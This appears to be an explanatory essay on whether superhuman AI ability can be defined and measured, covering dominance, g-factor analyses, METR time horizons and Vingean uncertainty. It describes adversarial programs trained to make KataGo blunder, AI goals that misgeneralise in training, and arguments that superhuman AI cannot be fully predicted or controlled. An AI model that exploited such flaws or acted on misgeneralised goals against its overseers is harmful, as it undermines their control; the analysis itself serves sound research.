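Häggström explains in a footnote that intelligence, even though it has many dimensions, can be said to increase when it rises on at least one of them and falls on none. Similarly, one mind dominates another if it is ahead on at least one dimension and behind on none. The table shows invented scores out of 100 for the best human and two AI systems.

| | Best human | System A | System B |
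|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing illnesses | 80 | 90 | 99 |
| Translating contracts | 75 | 85 | 98 |
| Planning delivery routes | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| Average if all tasks count equally | 75.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Average if route planning counts for 80% | 71.5 | 77.5 | 67.7 |

System A dominates the human. It comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, so nobody has to agree on the weights. System B doesn't dominate anyone. It has the highest average if the tasks count equally and the lowest if route planning counts for most, so a hospital and a courier company could reasonably disagree about whether it is better than the human. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each task, so we can't use it to tell whether System A is slightly or vastly better than the human.

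In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any formula for combining abilities into one score is arbitrary, because a similarly plausible formula would give a very different score. This is a serious problem for System B but not for System A. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect real systems to resemble System B, since people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI is built differently from human brains. This forecast could be wrong, but it is a much better objection than the claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

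A single human advantage, however trivial, is enough to rule out strict dominance. Most definitions instead require superiority in "virtually all" domains. A system could then be worse than people at whistling and still qualify, but somebody still has to weigh the domains, if only to decide that whistling is trivial and raising children isn't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, don't think the danger depends on how we define intelligence, just as a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains explains the difference, whatever we call it. Astral Codex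 Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) makes a similar point, that arguments for an intelligence explosion need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do.

This is a good answer to Kelly. Squirrels, his own example, have better memories for acorns than we do, so humans don't dominate them in the strict sense, but that doesn't protect a squirrel when people want to cut down its tree. The reply is less useful for prediction. We know what fire does because people have watched things burn, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. To predict what one would do, we have to specify which abilities it has.

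### Why test scores rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which psychologists call *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. If abilities were unrelated, an AI system would be very unlikely to surpass people at all of them, because it would have to overtake people separately on each one.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a person taking a set of tests. He calculated how strongly scores on different tests correlate, then found the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models and five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science, this combination captured 90% of that variation.

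Some of that comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. A larger analysis of 156 models on ten tests, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *AGC-Bench* (2026) compared 83 models across six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation between them. One factor still accounted for 76.8% after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Creative ability in these models therefore seems partly separate from reasoning, which is some evidence against a single factor behind all abilities.

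A common factor doesn't prove that the models have one underlying ability. Krakauer notes that the models learn from overlapping text, and that companies work to raise their models' scores on well-known tests. Either could make the scores rise together.

These analyses also compare models only with one another. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 at mathematics and 4, 6 and 8 at repairing bicycles, while a typical person scores 50 at both. The models' scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet the best model is far better than the person at mathematics and far worse at repairing bicycles.

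### Jagged ability

Real AI systems have this kind of profile. They do well on hard science questions but still struggle to interpret everyday scenes reliably or handle objects dexterously, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note. Their architecture and training data differ from ours, so there is no reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for them as for us.

Differences among models may also be getting harder to explain with a single factor. On a set of four tests, Krakauer's common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. He links the decline to models that reason at length before answering, which gained most on difficult mathematics and science. As he acknowledges, four models are too few to confirm this. With so few, even random scores would produce a factor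 that accounted for much of the variation.

After he removed the common factor from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he also takes as a sign of specialisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all five tests had nearly equal weight in the factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must sum to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary about equally and always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. Competition mathematics still rose with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding, which is more informative.

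Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. They warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system from one test. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they can handle the range of situations people handle. A bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system is stupid either, just as nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no human would notice, but later experiments found that such programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see.

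Even so, it matters a great deal whether someone else can trigger the mistake whenever they like.

### A superhuman program that loses at Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained other programs solely to beat it. Ordinary Go programs learn to play well against good opponents, but these adversaries only had to find positions that KataGo handled badly. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

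The adversaries won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn the method and use it to consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help during the game.

Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. Practice against known attacks evidently didn't give the program whatever understanding of the position it lacked.

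These results show that calling a program "superhuman" can depend on averaging over typical opponents. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary players but only 3% against someone who knows the trick. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, the program still wins 99.8% of its games overall, yet anyone who learns the trick can beat it almost every time. The claim "better than every human at Go" was true while humans played normally, but it became false when some of them learned the attack.

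This offers little comfort, because Wang and colleagues could train against KataGo repeatedly while the program didn't adapt to them. People facing a hostile superintelligence might get no chance to practice, and a more general system might notice that it kept losing in the same way and adapt. But nobody has shown that greater general ability removes weaknesses of this kind. A company that relies on an AI system to guard its computers should care more about the system's worst-case performance than its average performance.

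### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person depends on a measure of intelligence that existing measures and capability indices probably can't provide. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that drawing an intelligence explosion as a steep curve has the same problem, because intelligence can't grow exponentially without a scale on which to measure it. People who expect an explosion can avoid this problem by predicting something countable, such as how many months AI systems will need to make the next tenfold improvement in AI software efficiency.

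The claim that AI will outperform the best humans at every task on a stated list still makes sense if intelligence is not one quantity. A claim about "virtually all domains" does too, provided the person making it says which exceptions would count against it. In both cases, they should also specify whether the system has to win on average or against people who are looking for its weaknesses, since the Go program KataGo wins on average but fails against such people.

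AI could become far better than people at a few important things, such as finding security flaws or designing drugs, and remain worse at many others. This narrower claim is the easiest to defend, and it may matter most. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, or AI to be better than people at everything. Uneven ability doesn't count against it, because a system can break into computers without knowing how to repair a bicycle. Even Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, though he would call them different from us rather than smarter.

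## Can the distance between human and superhuman ability be measured?

The distance can be measured for some tasks, but in dollars, hours or games won rather than in units of intelligence. Nobody has a scale that gives "ten times smarter than a human" an exact meaning, and many current tests of AI stop being useful once a system is well past the best people.

### Rank, interval and ratio scales

A rank scale puts things in order without giving distances. If we know only the order in which runners finished a race, we can't tell whether the winner was ahead by a stride or a lap. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 0°C is only the point where water freezes, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale has a true zero as well as equal steps. In kelvins, which start at absolute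 zero, 10°C is about 283 and 20°C is about 293, so 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter.

Saying that an AI is better than every human requires only a rank scale. Saying that one model was a bigger leap than the last requires an interval scale, and saying that a model is ten times smarter requires a ratio scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability doesn't even have an interval scale. A score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to match what people care about. Sprinting meets both conditions, since someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Football doesn't meet the second, because a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer, even though a stopwatch measures running speed on a ratio scale. Similarly, someone who gets six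 out of ten in a maths test when you get four is probably better at maths than you, but not 50% better.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. "Twice as fast" compares the size of two gains, so it needs an interval scale, on which every point represents the same amount of progress. If recent points on the tests were easier to earn than older ones, the true speed-up would be smaller. Outsiders can't judge this well because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

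### Why a superintelligence can't have an IQ of 1,000

An IQ score is a rank within a population. In the classical method, test makers rank people by their total scores, fit the ranking to a bell curve, and set the scale so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. About one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is two standard deviations above average, and about one in 740 scores 145 or higher, which is three.

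IQ scores stop describing real people above about 195, the score the top person would get if we ranked everyone on Earth. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, more than nine times as many people as are alive. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, or one person in 10^784, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Because an IQ of 1,000 describes nobody, we can't use it to infer what a machine with that score could do.

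Ratios of IQs don't work within the human range either. The average is 100 only by convention, and if psychologists had set it at zero, ratios would make everyone above average infinitely smarter than the average person. It is also true only by stipulation, as Lewis puts it, that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

### What a chess rating measures

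Elo ratings, which chess players use, are better because they predict something. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a lead of 800 points, −d/400 is −2, and 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Odds, if there are no draws |
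|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1,000 to 1 |

Chess ratings form an interval scale, since 100 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent. The odds form a ratio scale, on which a player with zero strength loses to everyone and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. "A hundred times stronger" therefore has an exact meaning in chess if it refers to the odds of winning.

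Magnus Carlsen's chess rating was about 2,840 in 2025, and lists that rate chess engines put Stockfish a little above 3,600. These ratings aren't directly comparable, because Carlsen's comes from games against people and Stockfish's comes from games against other engines. The organisers of an engine list could add 500 points to every rating on it without changing any prediction about games between engines, so the gap between the human and engine ratings is partly a matter of convention. If both ratings were on the same scale, the gap would predict that Carlsen would score about one point in 100 games against Stockfish. Lewis thinks the best engines would never lose to a human, however many games they played.

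Draws limit how large a rating lead can be measured, even within one pool of players. Suppose a perfect player wins 90% of its games against some grandmaster and draws the rest. Its average score of 0.95 corresponds to a rating lead of 512 points. It can't increase that lead by understanding chess more deeply, because it already plays perfectly. Top engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions. Differences between the engines then show up in the results again, but Lewis wonders whether they are still playing chess.

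No machine can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because a careful child can already play it perfectly. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts such simple games with "rich" problems, where more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Its example also shows how easily a simple problem can become a rich one. The game on paper can be fully explored, but the ways of beating a particular person at it cannot, because that person might be open to distraction or a bribe. AI can far surpass humans only at tasks where much better performance than ours is possible, and nobody knows how much better it could be in most kinds of work.

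### A measure for every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that isn't tied to one game or to human performance. It is an agent's average success over every task a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing actions from everything it has observed so far.
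- μ is an environment: a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
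- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

If only two environments existed, a maze that takes a 2-bit program to describe and a market that takes a 5-bit program, the maze would get a weight of 1/4 and the market 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) Suppose agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, and agent B can expect 0.6 and 1.0. Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.231, and agent B scores 0.6/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.181, so A is more intelligent by this measure.

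The measure has two main problems. First, nobody can compute it, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment and the real sum has infinitely many terms. Second, the ranking depends on the reference machine. For example, the machine's programming language might have a short command for markets and none for mazes, so that the market takes 2 bits and the maze takes 5.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
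|---|---|---|
| Maze 2 bits, market 5 bits | 0.231 | 0.181 |
| Maze 5 bits, market 2 bits | 0.078 | 0.269 |

B now scores more than three times as high as A, though neither agent has changed. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this can happen in the full measure too. With a suitably chosen machine, any computable agent, however simple, can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. An agent that is ideal for one machine can do very badly on another, and nobody has a principled way to pick the right machine.

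Even if both problems were solved, "ten times smarter" might be impossible on this measure. In the first version of the toy case, an agent that got full reward in both environments would score 0.281, only 22% more than A. Rewards have a maximum, so scores do too, and no agent can score ten times as high as one that already gets more than a tenth of the maximum.

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the measure only to give their discussion a formal basis. It lets them treat intelligence as a continuum, with AGI and ASI at different points and AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, at the upper end. No computer can run AIXI, but more powerful systems could come closer to it. The researchers also suggest counting only tasks that people care about now or might care about later, though someone would have to choose those tasks.

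### Time horizons

Practical tests use a limited set of tasks, and many have a built-in maximum. Chojecki's scale, for example, converts each result into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for something like the performance of an expert team. A system that matched the team and a system that was a hundred times better would both score 1.

METR's time horizons have no such cap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only five minutes.

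To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as described in *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

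The method can find the limit of a model's ability only if the model usually fails some of the tasks. By early 2026, METR was running short of such tasks. It estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR listed the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least 16 hours" because METR had too few tasks that long to trust any higher figure.

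METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. On some tasks, there is no superhuman margin to measure yet. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they looked at useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

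Using longer tasks only postpones the problem. To time a month-long task, METR would have to pay several experts for a month each, and for a task that no human can do, there is no human time to record. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have taken to discover general relativity in 1915. The answer may be "never", which can't be expressed as a time horizon.

Hours have a true zero, so a ten-hour horizon is twice as long as a five-hour one, but the model with the longer horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the update to Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth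 in hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another distortion. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

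How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired when both did the same tasks from METR's code, so a task that took the hired people two hours might take the engineers 12 minutes.

Horizons on test tasks can also be much longer than horizons at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This puts the task length at which the agents succeed half the time at a few hours at most, well below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured on its test tasks in the spring. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap exists because tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that it is growing.

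### Capability indices

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its formula resembles Elo's, with models playing against tests instead of each other:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model scores about 27% when its capability is one unit below the test's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and about 88% when its capability is two units above. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Each model has taken only some of the tests, but fitting the scores together lets Epoch AI compare models that have few tests in common.

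The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index was new and scores 150 now, only because Epoch AI changed the scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. That is 17 points higher than GPT-5's score, but it doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra is 11% more capable. The distances between scores depend on the assumed S-curve, and Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data about as well.

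The formula is also overly sensitive to small score differences near the top of a test's range. With α at 1, going from 50% to 51% on a test raises a model's estimated capability by 0.04 units, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70. A few wrong answer keys would hardly matter for an average model, but they could greatly change a very strong model's position on the index. Harder tests can fix this for a while, but somebody has to write them and know the answers.

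Harder tests can also change what the index measures. Epoch AI found that its index had been rising faster since 2024. It acknowledges in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the measures showing this acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their training. Lewis notes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around the time companies began to build reasoning models. If the index came to depend more on what those models are good at, it would rise faster even if their other abilities didn't improve any faster. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive".

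Even if all these problems were solved, the index wouldn't measure how far AI is from humans. Epoch AI fits it to the scores of language models, and the formula might poorly fit a person with a different mix of strengths.

### Predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure without a human ceiling. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material it hasn't seen, before it is trained to be a useful assistant. Lower scores are better. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%. At 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says a model started to produce groundbreaking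 mathematics, the probability is about 47%.

A model can keep improving at prediction long after it has passed every exam written for people, so this measure might last longer than the others. But the number doesn't show what a model can do. Nobody knew in advance that models would start producing new mathematics at around 0.76, and OpenAI expects further important abilities at 0.68 to 0.7 without knowing what they will be. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the post lists other weaknesses: developers test on different data, reasoning step by step makes models more capable without lowering the number, and nobody knows how low the number can go.

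The second of these is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly everything OpenAI's models gained between the two came from later training and reasoning, which this measure leaves out. Some comparisons between companies are possible, since Microsoft reported 0.819 for one of its models using OpenAI's data and method of dividing text into pieces.

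### What can still be measured above human level

A chain of contests between AI systems could measure ability far above ours, even if no human could compete with the strongest systems. Suppose system A wins nine games out of ten against the best human, and system B wins nine out of ten against A, with no draws. Each has odds of 9 to 1, so if the Elo model holds, B's odds against the human are 81 to 1. This fails if strength against one opponent doesn't carry over to the next, as when weak Go programs beat KataGo by exploiting one flaw. The odds also measure only how often a system wins. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming competitions has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't a thousand times better at programming. Where people choose the winner, as in rankings based on which of two answers users prefer, the judges must be able to recognise the better answer.

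Cost and speed are ratio scales, provided the quality of the work stays the same. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then tested six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so on this task even the best of these systems was better value than a human only on small budgets.

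With a measure like this, "a tenth of the cost" can be taken literally. OpenAI tried a looser measure by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are opinions about hypothetical trades, but they are in units a manager can use.

An AI system's costs can't be compared with human costs when no human could match its work at any price, but systems can still be compared with each other. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen, one of 5- to 10-fold a year and one of 13-fold. Because the score is fixed, falling prices don't show that the best systems are getting smarter.

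Open problems are the most direct test of whether a system can do what people haven't done. Their answers can't have been in the training data, and in mathematics a computer can often check a proof, even one that people struggle to follow. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Even when a computer has checked a proof, experts still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant.

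The number of solved problems means little unless we also know how many the system tried and what each attempt cost. A system that solves 20 of 1,000 problems on a budget of $50,000 each has solved more than one that solves 12 of 100 at $500 each, but its success rate is 2% rather than 12%, with 100 times the budget per problem. A fair test would fix the list of problems and the budget in advance and publish the failures.

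Even then, solved problems don't all demonstrate the same amount of ability. Generations of specialists have tried and failed to solve some open problems, while others remain open because hardly anyone has tried them, and it can be hard to tell which is which until someone finds a solution.

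## Why is superhuman ability hard to imagine?

Superhuman ability is hard to imagine partly because a person would have to be as capable as a superhuman system to work out everything it would do. The rest of the difficulty is psychological. People give machines human motives, misjudge exponential growth and treat the range of human ability as if it were the whole range of possible ability. These habits often lead people to underestimate future AI, but people can also overestimate it.

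### A story nobody could write

Vinge ran into the logical problem as a writer. He had planned a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and he once tried to write a similar one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". An author can tell readers that a character is brilliant, but still has to think of the character's brilliant plan.

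The argument behind this is easiest to follow in chess:

1. Suppose you could predict every move that a stronger player would make, in any position.
2. Whenever it was your turn, you could ask what that player would do and make that move.
3. You would then play as well as the stronger player.
4. But you are the weaker player, so you can't predict every move.

An amateur chess player must get some of a grandmaster's moves wrong, but can often guess the next one, for example when only one move saves the queen. An amateur who guesses right 95% of the time has only about a 13% chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game, if the guesses are independent, and the move the amateur misses may be the one that wins.

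Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that a person must make the prediction without a machine's help. A reader objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone who examined one position a second and never slept would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The argument is therefore about predictions that arrive in time to be useful. People could eventually follow the reasoning of a system that thinks like a person but much faster, though far too late to anticipate it.

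### Predicting the result but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so a program whose moves they could predict could never have beaten him. They did know how the program chose its moves and that it would try to win. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome.

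Knowing how well a player will do is separate from knowing which moves it will make, as a thought experiment from Arbital shows. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

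*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. Even without knowing which way the car will turn at any junction, you can predict that you will arrive, because your friend wants to get you there and knows the way.

Some commenters on the essay didn't find it remarkable that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Nobody can predict a pinball's path, but everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on. Another commenter replied that the pinball is a different case. If you know how likely the ball is to go each way at every bumper, you can work out that it will reach the bottom. But you can have a probability for each of Kasparov's moves and still not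 know that he will win, unless you also know that he is trying to. The thermostat is a better comparison, and it makes Vingean uncertainty less mysterious, because it shows that we can predict the result whenever we know a system's goal and know that the system can reach it.

### Rich domains

Vinge's argument works only if there are better strategies that people can't find. It fails for noughts and crosses, because people can already play that game perfectly.

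*rich domain*, a short encyclopedia entry, sets two conditions for calling a domain "rich" relative to our own intelligence. The first is that its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search through them for all the best ones. The second is that what we know of its workings doesn't let us easily rule out particular events or the possibility that someone could reach a particular goal.

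Chess meets only the first condition if we imagine, as *logical game* does, a universe that contains only the board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. Vinge's argument still works there because nobody can find all the best moves, but we can be certain that no pawn will ever move backwards. Surprises can go further when the second condition is also met. In a real room, a player could also drug the opponent or tamper with the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated, as Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out. A programmer who thinks of chess as a game on a board may not consider either option.

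Real systems can also find solutions their designers hadn't considered. The entry on rich domains describes an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, that was set the task of producing a clock circuit. It made the transistors into a radio and built the clock from that. The algorithm was far less intelligent than a human, so a surprising solution is poor evidence that a system is smarter than its makers. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that a system can be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, if it searches a part of the problem that people find hard to think about. The weak programs that beat KataGo did something similar.

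### Where the argument stops

People can recognise a correct answer that they couldn't have predicted. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 works. If a company accepts only answers that pass such a check, it can predict that every accepted answer will be right, however clever the system that found it. This works well for arithmetic and formal proofs, but nobody can check a plan to reform a country's pensions without waiting decades for the results.

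The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with superhuman AI, since the laws of physics make many outcomes impossible for any agent. Bostrom was more confident. He expected such an AI to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought its values would largely determine what the world became. But physical limits are only as reliable as our understanding of physics, and scholars of the tenth century would have ruled out much of what people did in the twentieth.

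Vingean uncertainty is also much less comforting when nobody knows the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers could predict the result because they had given the program its goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers of advanced AI can't count on this, and they call the difficulty the prediction problem. If a system's "goal" is only a summary of what it tends to do, developers can't know the goal without already knowing what the system will do. If the system learns its goal in training, developers may misread it. A robot trained to find the red square in a labyrinth might seem to have learned to solve labyrinths, but start painting every floor red once somebody gives it paint. Developers could avoid the problem by building a known goal into the system, but the most promising AI systems don't work that way.

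People can still make some predictions without knowing the goal. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's essay on an email list, Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly predicts human behaviour well enough to keep away from us, even though it doesn't know what a lepidopterist wants with it. In the essay, Vinge had described science-fiction writers as facing "an opaque wall across the future". In the debate, he made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would produce progress that was "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and admitted that he liked to speculate about it anyway.

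### Does unpredictability make safe AI impossible?

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its ultimate goals, and that completely safe AI will therefore always be impossible. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The same proof appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

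The proof shows only that a person can't predict every one of the system's decisions unaided. Someone could predict 99 decisions out of 100 without being as smart as the system, if the hundredth was the one that required brilliance, so the proof's contradiction doesn't arise. A person can also predict that a superintelligence will answer "four" when asked for two plus two. And an engineer could learn the system's decision by running an exact copy on the same input, without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and that we can predict enough about the AIs we design to make them safer. With these limits, his claim is close to Vinge's original argument.

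His conclusion about safety needs another premise. You can know that a lift is safe if you know it won't fall, even if you can't predict which floors it will stop at. It may also be impossible to predict that a superintelligence will avoid certain outcomes, but this proof doesn't establish that.

Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject a similar argument by other researchers because it would also imply that nobody can make a reliable calculator. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet companies make reliable calculators. But they add that a calculator does a few simple things, while a highly intelligent system could probably carry out any computation, so its developers would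 have to show that they had made it predictable.

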